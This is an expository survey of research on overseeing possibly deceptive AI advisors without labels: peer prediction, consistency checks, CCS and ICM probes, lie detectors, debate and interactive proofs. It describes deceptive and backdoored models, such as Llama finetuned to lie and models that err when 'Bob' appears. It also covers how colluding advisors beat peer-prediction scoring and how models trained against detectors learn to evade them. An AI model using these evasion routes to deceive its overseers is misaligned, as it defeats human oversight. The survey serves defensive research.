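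Grouping models by their answers matters when the overseer doesn't know which ones are related. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Berti-Equille simulated a hidden bloc by adding fake agents that all gave the same wrong answer to science questions. Grouping by agreement kept accuracy at about 72% even when the bloc was a majority. A rule based on shared errors reached only 46%, because it measured errors against the current consensus, and the bloc's wrong answers no longer counted as errors once the bloc controlled that consensus.

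Giving each base model one vote can also discard good evidence. Berti-Equille reran the comparison on 713 smaller pools of agents per benchmark. On MMLU, this method beat a majority vote in 98% of randomly drawn pools where the largest group was not the most accurate, with a median gain of 10 points. When the largest group was the most accurate, it did worse than a majority vote in 84% of random pools, by a median of 3 points. On TruthfulQA, which offers popular misconceptions as wrong answers, it did worse in most pools of either kind.

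Agents may agree because they are copies or because they are right, and without labels the overseer can't tell which, since the answers alone look much the same either way. Berti-Equille tried two statistics that might have predicted whether down-weighting would help, and across the four benchmarks both did about as well as chance.

With 20 labelled questions, following the agent that got the most right beat every method of combining answers on three benchmarks. On the fourth, almost every agent was right about almost everything. On the 160 MMLU questions, the chosen agent was right 80.5% of the time, against 71.1% for BP-TD. Twenty labels are enough because the agents differ so much in accuracy. An agent that is right 80% of the time will get about 16 of the 20 right, and one that is right 45% of the time will get about nine. The combined vote still gives weight to agents that are much worse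 than the best one.

The labels need to be used to choose an agent. Using ten of them to tune BP-TD's grouping threshold gave 66.9% on MMLU, below the 71.3% it achieved by setting its own threshold. All the agents were fairly small open models, and frontier models might overlap less or more. Picking the best performer on a few checked questions relies on it behaving the same way on the rest, which a strategic advisor may not do.

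### Peer prediction

Voting methods need answers that can match exactly, so they can't compare essays or long chains of reasoning. *Peer prediction* scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other advisors' answers. Economists developed it to reward honest reporting when nobody can verify the reports. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to language models.

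Three roles are involved. The *source* is the advisor being scored, the *target* is another advisor who answered the same question, and the *expert* is a separate model, possibly a very weak one. The expert estimates the probability of the target's answer twice, once without seeing the source's answer and once after reading it. The source's score is the difference in logarithms:

score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

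The source earns 1.32 bits if its answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, and loses 1 bit if its answer lowers the estimate from 20% to 10%. Every advisor takes a turn as source with every other advisor as target, and the scores are added up over all pairs and experts, without the expert ever having to decide who is right.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule, meaning that an advisor that expects the others to be honest can't raise its expected score by lying. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives an advisor a higher expected score. The theorem assumes that all the advisors and experts share the same beliefs about how the advisors' private answers are correlated. A second theorem relaxes this assumption for large groups whose beliefs come from the same population, and shows that honesty is then close to optimal. In both theorems,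 honesty means reporting what one believes, so advisors can still score well by reporting a misconception that many of them hold.

For the training experiment, the team finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then tried to restore it without labels. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered each question, and a model with only 0.135 billion parameters served as the expert. Training on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than training on the judgments of a model that graded answers directly, even one with 7 billion parameters.

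In tests that scored answers without further training, direct graders were worse than random guessing at telling honest from deceptive answers when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert that can't solve the question has to rely on the source's answer, so a misleading source does more visible harm. The same pattern appeared with a model that had learned to mislead through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to deceive.

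Stronger experts did not help. In one comparison, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, −0.04 with 3 billion and −0.16 with 7 billion. A strong expert needs the source less, which could explain a correlation near zero but not a negative one. Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, almost zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

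### Relabelling and collusion

Peer prediction still has the sign problem. In the proof, an honest advisor's expected score is the *mutual information* between its answer and the target's, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Swapping every yes and no leaves that quantity unchanged. If all the advisors lie by the same one-to-one rule and the expert has learned to expect it, they get the same expected score as they would for honesty. The theorem rules out equilibria that score higher than the honest one, but not equilibria like this that tie with it.

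A single contrary advisor can also score well. If an expert knows how the answers of A, B and C from the earlier example relate to one another, A scores an average of 0.054 bits per target, C scores 0.047 and B scores 0.036. C outscores B, even though C is usually wrong, because its accuracy is further from chance. An expert that assumed C was honest would penalise it instead.

Collusion is a greater danger. The theorem assumes that each advisor bases its report only on its own private answer, so it doesn't cover advisors that share a script. Suppose ten advisors answer questions for which yes and no are equally likely to be correct. Eight are honest and right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The other two are liars that repeat the same random script. If the expert has learned how each pair behaves, each honest advisor scores about 0.10 bits from each of the other seven honest ones,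 or 0.67 in total. Each liar scores a full bit from its partner, so the two liars rank highest. There would have to be twelve honest advisors for each of them to outscore the liars.

Qiu and colleagues tested an easier case, in which the deceptive advisors received the same instruction to mislead but no common script. With four advisors and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored below the honest advisors, but two or three deceivers scored above them. A 0.36-billion-parameter expert still favoured the honest advisors with two deceivers, but its results were mixed with three. The team calls guarantees against collusion an open problem.

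### Dishonest majorities

An overseer that can check a few answers itself can cope with a dishonest majority. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) consider an overseer that wants to pick the best items from a long list using a large group of raters, only a fraction α of whom are reliable. The rest may collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave.

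Checking is unavoidable if α, the fraction of raters who are reliable, is below one half. The dishonest raters can copy the reliable group's pattern of ratings but shuffle which items it applies to. Their group is then as large and consistent as the reliable group, so no one can tell from the ratings alone which is which.

Reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they form a cluster containing a share α of all raters. Dishonest raters need a cluster at least as large to be convincing, and at most 1/α separate clusters of that size can exist. If α = 0.2, there are at most five. The overseer can rate a few randomly chosen items itself and keep the cluster whose ratings best match its own.

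In practice each rater sees only a few items, so two raters may have none in common and can't be compared directly. Steinhardt and colleagues instead fill in the whole table of ratings under a constraint that favours a small number of shared patterns. They also make every rater select the same number of top items. Otherwise a spammer could gain influence by rating half the list highly when only a tenth of it is good.

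With 99% probability, the items selected this way are on average at most ε worse than the true best ones, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. If there are as many raters as items, neither the overseer's work nor each rater's grows with the length of the list. The number of checks the overseer must make grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the permitted error roughly quadruples it. In the theorem, the number of ratings each rater must give grows as 1/(α³ε⁴), where α is the share of raters who are reliable, so halving that share multiplies the number of ratings by eight.

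*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) extends the approach from ratings to almost any kind of data. A fraction α of the data is genuine, and an adversary may have chosen the rest. Fake data that closely resembles the genuine data can shift an estimate only slightly, and fake data different enough to shift it further forms a separate cluster. The learner can therefore produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, much as list decoding does for a jammed message. When the learner estimates an average, the best candidate's error is roughly proportional to 1/√α.

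Choosing from the list takes little trusted data, on the order of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Suppose one of five candidates is right 95% of the time and the others are right half the time. If you pick the candidate that does best on 20 checked questions, you will find the good one at least 97% of the time. With a hundred candidates, 30 checked questions give the same confidence.

The checks can't improve a candidate that is only roughly right. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms could produce only low-accuracy lists, so the final choice had a large error. Results are better for some simple tasks. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) shows that, given some verified data, a learner can find the cut-off that separates yes items from no items even when most of the crowd is adversarial.

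Applying these results to AI advisors raises two difficulties. First, Steinhardt and colleagues assume that reliable raters err independently, but honest language models often make the same mistakes. A cluster of honest models may therefore agree on wrong answers, which the overseer will notice only if it happens to check them. Second, α is the share of advisors that are reliable, so anyone who can run thousands of copies of a dishonest model can make it very small. An overseer should therefore limit how many advisors each developer or base model can supply.

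Steinhardt and colleagues also have the overseer rate its items only after everyone else has finished, because dishonest advisors that knew in advance which questions the overseer would check could answer those correctly and lie on the rest.

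## Checking one model for consistency

An overseer with only one advisor can't check for agreement between sources, but it can check whether the advisor's answers agree with one another. If it has access to the advisor's internal states, it can also look there for what the model represents as true. Both approaches rely on true statements never contradicting each other, but carefully constructed false statements can be consistent too.

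### Contradictions between answers

Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. We can tell before the tournament that at least one of these forecasts is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed searching for such contradictions wherever people can't judge single answers. A contradiction proves that the model has made a mistake, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong.

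Consistency checks work even on models far better than the overseer. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates positions from −1 (lost) to 1 (won). Even an amateur can confirm that rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no castling does not change the position's value. In 200,000 random positions of this kind, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Failures became rarer as Leela played better, but slowly. When it searched eight times as many positions before answering, failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An evolutionary algorithm that looked for contradictory ratings found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did.

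Consistency checks can be used even when people disagree about the right answer. The same team asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether suspects should get bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

Forecasts suit this method well because their outcomes aren't known until later and the laws of probability supply plenty of rules to check them against. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses ten such rules. The table lists five of them and shows how two useless forecasters would do. One always says 50%, and the other reverses perfectly consistent forecasts, reporting 30% as 70%.

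| Rule | Always 50% | Reversed forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | passes | passes |
| Two wordings of one question get the same forecast | passes | passes |
| If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | passes | usually fails |
| P(A and B) is at most P(A) and at most P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | passes | usually fails |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | fails | usually fails |

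To put violations of different rules on one scale, Paleka and colleagues ask how much a trader could be certain of winning by betting against the forecasts. The bets go through an automated market that opens at the model's probabilities. A trader who moves a probability from p to p′ receives ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. Suppose the model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. The trader moves both to 50%, loses 0.18 on the winner and gains 0.22 on the loser, for a sure profit of 0.04. If the model gives p to an event and q to its negation, the largest sure profit is

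−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

which is zero when p and q add up to 1. The same ten-point gap counts for more near certainty. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give 0.010, while 89% and 1% give 0.057.

The team then checked whether consistent forecasters were also accurate, using language models from 2024 and questions whose outcomes were already known. The trader's profit, averaged over all ten rules, had a correlation of 0.62 with forecasting error on questions from prediction sites and 0.49 on questions made from news articles. The correlation was highest for the rule about conditional probabilities, at 0.92 and 0.71. For the negation rule, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. The test included only a few forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues point out that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains some of the correlation.

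The team also tried to make a model consistent by replacing GPT-4o-mini's contradictory forecasts with the trader's consistent ones. The resulting forecasts broke the rules used for the correction less often, but they weren't reliably more accurate or better on the other rules. A forecaster could obey all ten rules and still be badly wrong, because any probability distribution over possible futures obeys them. A strategic advisor could answer every question from one false account of the world, but it would have to remember that account across separate conversations, and follow-up questions can make that harder.

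### Contrast-consistent search

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something from them, such as whether the text is true. Researchers normally train probes on labelled examples. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for training probes without labels.

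CCS turns each yes/no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

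loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the negation rule again. The second penalises the probe for assigning 0.5 to everything, which would satisfy the first term. A probe that assigns 0.9 to a statement and 0.2 to its negation has a loss of 0.05, while one that assigns 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that made them choose both answers equally often, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prefix may just have confused the model rather than led it to give answers it internally represented as false. Burns and colleagues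 did not test CCS on a model that was actively lying.

CCS has the same sign problem as a group of advisors without labels, because a consistent probe has the same loss when true and false are swapped. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe both ways and reported the better result, which requires labels. In principle, the overseer could use conjunctions instead. "A and B" is true less often than A alone, but a reversed probe would label it true more often.

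A more serious problem is that properties other than truth can also satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no property of the questions does so perfectly. For example, a probe has a loss of exactly zero if it answers p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for questions with an odd number. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe. What training finds depends on which features stand out in the activations, and the loss gives no reason to expect it to be truth.

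The team then made other features stand out. They had the model Chinchilla classify film reviews as positive or negative, after adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. CCS and two other unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word with complete accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. Even when the prompt described only her general attitude to a topic, almost half of the CCS probes learned what she would say about it. Those probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

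The loss may have contributed little to the method's accuracy. Burns and colleagues also tried simply taking the direction along which the paired activations differed most, and that was right 70.1% of the time.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went back from activations to the model's predictions. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from all the others. If the labels follow a concept that the model understands, such as mathematical correctness, the rest of the set makes each label easy to guess. The score for a set of labels is

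score = α × Σ log P(labelᵢ | claimᵢ, all other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

where α sets how much predictability counts. The penalty for contradictions is there because a set in which every label is "true" would also be very predictable. Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
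2. Pick another claim, or one that already has a label. Show the model the labelled claims as examples and give this claim the label that the model finds more likely.
3. Look for contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both marked true. Relabel each contradictory pair in whichever consistent way scores best.
4. Keep the change if the score goes up. If it goes down, keep the change only with some probability, which is smaller for larger drops and shrinks as the search goes on.
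5. Repeat from step 2, then finetune the model on the finished labels.

The random starting labels have only a limited effect. Even when all of them were wrong, accuracy on one benchmark dropped only moderately, because later steps can correct earlier labels. The model has also already learned roughly what "true" and "false" mean, so ICM, unlike CCS, has a way to determine which group of statements to label true.

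Wen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 models trained only to predict text. The CCS figures in the table are for the best layer and the better of the two signs.

| Task | Trained on human or correct labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
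| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

The Alpaca labels came from crowd workers, and the other labels were correct answers. People were right about 60% of the time on the blog posts, so ICM brought out an ability that the model could not have learned from human labels. The team also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another Anthropic model scored it about the same on average as an assistant trained on human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

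Two further results suggest that ICM's labels reflect the model's own understanding of the task. When the researchers randomly corrupted the correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, models learned less from them than from ICM's, so ICM's mistakes seem to fit that understanding. In the other test, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

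### What a human would believe

ICM can find only concepts that the model already has, and truth is not the only one that produces consistent, predictable labels. Suppose a model reading the files of a drug trial can tell that someone faked the data in a way reviewers would miss. ICM could label claims about the drug by whether they are true or by whether a careful reviewer would believe them. The reviewer would believe that the drug works, that a repeat of the trial should succeed and that the regulator was right to approve the drug. Those labels are as consistent with each other as the true ones are, and a model that has read a great deal of human writing can predict them just as well.

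A handful of labels may not help the overseer tell the two sets apart. If it can label only the questions that people get right, both sets will agree with every label. The sets differ on the questions that people get wrong, which are the ones the overseer needed the model for. Farquhar and colleagues expect that more sophisticated methods will still confuse a model's own knowledge with its simulation of someone else's. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to check whether the model has understood a concept the way they meant it.

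### Three harder tests

The benchmarks in these studies were also unusually convenient, with few distracting features, similar numbers of true and false claims, and a definite answer to every question. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these conveniences one at a time in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They compared the following methods with direct questions, random probes and methods that had the correct labels.

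| Method | How it works | Labels it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped prompting | The model labels claims, then relabels them with its earlier labels as examples | none |
| CCS | As above | none |
| Principal component probe | Follows the direction along which paired activations differ most | none |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Learns from simple statements about which of two numbers is larger | easy questions |
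| Combined probe | Minimises the CCS loss and the error on easy questions together | easy questions |
| Ensembles | Add up many random or principal component probes, weighted by agreement with the rest or by success on easy questions | none or easy questions |

The team replaced ICM with bootstrapped prompting because earlier work had found that the latter produced similarly accurate labels with far fewer resources. The last two rows reflect the team's own hopes that easy questions might steer a probe away from irrelevant features, and that at least one of many probes might track the truth.

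The first test added distracting features to maths problems in which the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding exclamation marks to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suspect that the professor's opinion hurt accuracy more because opinions stand out more to a language model than punctuation or grammar.

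Some features stood out so much that the methods picked them up instead of the one requested in the prompt. The team asked whether political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were factually correct. Every method except the ensembles of principal component probes tracked the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The team also asked which comments from a news site were sexually explicit. Every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity about as well as explicitness or better, so no method got both tasks right.

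The second test changed the mix of true and false claims. A security team that wants to spot malicious code, for instance, will mostly have harmless examples to train on. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands by an AI agent, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. They scored methods by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one. Random guessing scores 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, every method scored 0.75 or less except the easy-to-hard probe, which isn't trained on those examples. It scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

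On maths problems, CCS and the principal component probe did significantly worse when every solution in the training set was right than when half were right, but they did at least as well when every solution was wrong. The team had expected both imbalanced training sets to hurt performance, since subtracting the averages should remove the difference between true and false in either case.

In the third test, half the claims had no correct answer. They were statements of liberal or conservative values, mixed in with maths solutions. A good method would give high scores to right solutions, low scores to wrong ones and middling scores to the political claims. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in all the scores came from the maths:

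relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

Relative confidence approaches 1 if a method scores all the political claims near the middle of its range, and is 0.5 if the method is equally confident about the maths and the politics. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but none of the methods that worked without correct labels reached a relative confidence of 0.6. CCS partly separated the claims by dataset. Bootstrapped prompting did well on the maths but was just as confident about the politics.

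Combining methods helped in some cases, but neither of the team's two hopes was reliably met. The team also tried a remedy from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024). It sorts activations into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average, so that a distracting feature no longer dominates. This made no appreciable difference to the professor problem.

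The models in these tests answered without reasoning first, and the team did not finetune them on the labels it produced, so a stronger setup might do better. None of the models was trying to interfere, and one that was could make the results worse. An overseer who uses these methods has no labels to reveal a failure, and a probe that has learned political leaning still gives confident, consistent answers.

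### Why coherence might favour the truth

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set:

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

The most coherent set of answers doesn't always contain the most likely answer to each question. In one of their examples, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The other 70% put mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on chips, split evenly among the four combinations at 17.5% each. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on chips are each more popular than mayonnaise, at 35% against 30%, but mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair.

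This partly answers the worry about consistent falsehoods. A set of false answers outscores the true answers only if the model assigns it a higher probability, and pretraining on huge amounts of text makes most such sets improbable. Suppose a model gives a 99% chance to the standard account of some event and 1% to a conspiracy theory, and each account determines the answer to every question. The standard answers then have a coherence of −0.01, and the conspiracy theory's answers have −6.6.

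ICM has less of this protection because it predicts each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones. Given 99 answers from a conspiracy theorist, the model can predict the hundredth with certainty, so both sets get a perfect predictability score of zero. Qiu and colleagues note that philosophers worry about a similar circularity when beliefs can support each other.

The theory's guarantee also needs labels. It covers a method that balances coherence against the fit to N labelled questions, drawn at random. With probability 1 − δ, its accuracy is at least

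1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where G = log₂ e − 2 × (coherence of the correct answers)

If the correct answers have a coherence of −100, then 10,000 labels guarantee about 80% accuracy with 95% confidence, but 400 labels are too few to give any guarantee. The paper has only a conjecture about when coherence is enough for an overseer with no labels.

The most important assumption is that the pretrained model approximates well whatever process produces the correct answers. This is reasonable for questions that people mostly get right. But if the text the model learned from is mostly wrong about a question, the wrong answers may well be more coherent than the correct ones, and the theory then gives no reason to expect that checking for consistency will favor the correct ones.

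### Models trained to be wrong

To test whether a probe can find the truth when a model's answers are false, researchers need a model whose knowledge and errors they control. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) finetuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They could then train a probe on the truthful contexts and test whether it still tracked the truth when "Bob" appeared.

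It mostly did, especially in the middle layers. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. It used pairs of activations, as CCS does, but it also used labels. An overseer with labels for some questions that the model answers honestly could use the same method. However, training rewarded the quirky models only for the answers they gave, so it did not push them to disguise what they knew.

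### Lie detectors in training

Developers might want to use such a probe during training to teach a model not to lie. The obvious risk is that the model learns to tell lies that the probe misses. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that uses the probe only to decide who reviews an answer. A careful, expensive reviewer scores the answers that the probe flags, and a cheap reviewer that prefers a plausible lie to an awkward truth scores the rest. The method then trains a second model to predict these scores, and trains the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

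In the study, both reviewers were simulated. The truth beat a flagged lie about 88% of the time and an unflagged one only 27% of the time. With a detector that catches 60% of lies, the truth would win about 64% of comparisons. That may not be enough to teach honesty, because the scoring model can learn which kinds of lie the detector misses and reward those.

The result depended mainly on how many lies the detector caught. When it caught at least 90%, the trained models were mostly honest. With less sensitive detectors, the scoring model favoured undetected lies more clearly, and the models trained on its scores told more of them. Undetected deception was also less common in larger models. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, it fell from 34% of answers for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. Penalising every flagged answer, without using the expensive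 reviewer, worked about as well.

Keeping the detector out of the final stage of training probably helped too. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite other work in which models trained directly against a detector's scores learned to evade it unless strict limits were placed on how far training could change them.

When the detector's training data came from a different source than the answers it judged, it could catch most lies only by also flagging many honest answers. For the Qwen models, a detector set to catch 90% of lies flagged more than 30% of truthful answers. A developer therefore needs to train the detector on labelled lies that resemble the ones its own model would tell.

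## Questioning an advisor and checking its claims

Anyone can ask a model follow-up questions, while most overseers cannot read its activations. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a deceptive advisor has only that bit to falsify. Each follow-up question draws out more of the account behind the answer, which the overseer can check for consistency and against facts they can look up.

### Why unexpected questions help

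An honest witness answers a new question by recalling what happened, and the answers are consistent because they describe the same events. A liar has to invent an answer that fits everything already said. This gets harder as statements accumulate, since ten statements form 45 pairs that might conflict and twenty form 190. A liar can rehearse answers to the questions it expects, so an examiner learns most from questions the liar could not foresee.

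Suppose two employees blame a flat tyre for missing a meeting. Their manager asks each of them separately which tyre it was. If they are lying and each picks a tyre at random, they agree a quarter of the time. With three such unrehearsed questions, they agree on all three less than 2% of the time.

A lone liar who is asked which tyre went flat can name any tyre and remember the choice. Questioning will catch the liar only if they forget what they said, break a rule of logic or contradict something the examiner can check. An overseer can also restart the conversation with an AI advisor and ask again, so that it has no memory of its earlier answers. But two copies of one model may well invent the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that even different models often choose the same wrong answer. Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence of honesty.

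### Questioning an earlier copy

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) proposed a use for copies that works even if they all think alike. The team, at OpenAI, was studying debate, in which two advisors argue for different answers before a judge. People played all the roles, and the questions were short physics puzzles. Smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably tell which debater was honest.

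One cause was ambiguity. In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the trapped air. The ice alone does displace more water afterwards, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. The tub would overflow if the ice and air together displaced more water, but they don't. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could claim to have meant the reading that made that step true. The trick was hard to explain within the 250-character limit, and judges often missed it.

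Under the new rule, a debater can question a copy of its opponent taken just after the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know which step the debater will attack, so it can't choose its meaning to avoid the attack. The debater may ask several times, perhaps ten, and show the judge whichever answer it likes. If the copy says that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If it says ice and air, the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. The judge also sees if the copies contradict each other or refuse to answer.

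Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team approximated the rule by replaying debates from an earlier point whenever someone seemed to have changed their meaning. The team thought this helped but reported no success rate. The rule is easier to apply to a language model. An overseer with a single advisor can save the conversation after an important claim, ask what the claim means in several separate continuations, and then decide which part to challenge.

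### Separated provers

Complexity theorists study a similar situation, in which a *verifier* with limited time questions a *prover* that has unlimited computing power and may lie. Suppose the prover claims that a map with 100 borders can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. If the verifier asks for the colours of two neighbours, a lying prover can always name two different ones. But if there are two provers that can't communicate, neither knows what the other is asked, so to be sure of passing they have to agree on a complete colouring beforehand.

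The verifier never has to see the whole colouring. In each round, it picks a border at random and asks each prover for the colour of one of the two countries beside it, also chosen at random. The provers' answers must match if they are asked about the same country and differ if they are asked about different ones. When no valid colouring exists, there is at least one border where at least one of the four possible pairs of questions makes the provers break these rules. Each round therefore has at least a 1 in 400 chance of catching them, and their chance of passing 1,200 rounds is below 5%.

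The 2018 paper *AI safety via debate*, which proposed training AI through debate, uses the same theory to describe what a judge could learn. A judge who reads a single argument can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct answer has a proof short enough to check. Watching a debate between perfect players lets the judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Barnes and colleagues proved that questioning earlier copies extends this to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

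These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano later concluded in *Debate update* that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters themselves have enough computing power to verify, because a dishonest debater can build an argument so large that no one can find its flaw.

### Accepting an answer only on passed checks

A single untrusted advisor is enough if the verifier can check its work. Suppose the advisor multiplies two large matrices, A and B, and reports the product C. The verifier draws a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two differ at least half the time. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, one check takes about 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute the product by the standard method. A wrong answer passes ten checks, each with a new r, less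 than 0.1% of the time, whatever the advisor's motives, provided that the advisor commits to C before the verifier draws any r.

People make mistakes when they check things. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, designed a protocol that allows for this. Suppose q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c is the lowest chance that the reviewer performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

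q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The reviewer keeps a score that starts at 1, and multiplies it by 1/q̄ each time the claim passes a check. The reviewer accepts the claim if the score reaches 20, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out first. A false claim passes each check with a probability of at most q̄, and a failed check sets the score to zero, so the score's average never rises above 1 when the claim is false. The chance of accepting a false claim is therefore at most 1 in 20. A higher threshold lowers this limit.

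In their main example, a model proposes a conference schedule that it claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as two sessions with the same speaker not overlapping, and checks randomly chosen ones against fixed records. If one of 100 requirements is broken, each check has only a 1% chance of finding it, so an organiser who makes no mistakes needs 299 passed checks to accept the schedule. One who performs 90% of checks correctly needs 332, and would reject almost every good schedule if each mistake made a check fail. The protocol is practical only when a single check has a good chance of exposing a false claim, as with the matrices. The organiser can also ask about anything that looks suspicious, but these questions count towards acceptance only if a known share of the checks stays random.

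Zhang and colleagues have not tested the protocol on people. They simulated a looser version, in which one language model questions another about its answer and then accepts or rejects that answer, without prescribed checks or a score. The table shows how often the questioning model accepted an initial answer that the other model never changed. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder. J is Youden's index.

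| Answering model and questioner | Test | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 67% | 15% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 54% | 4% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73% | 37% | 0.37 |
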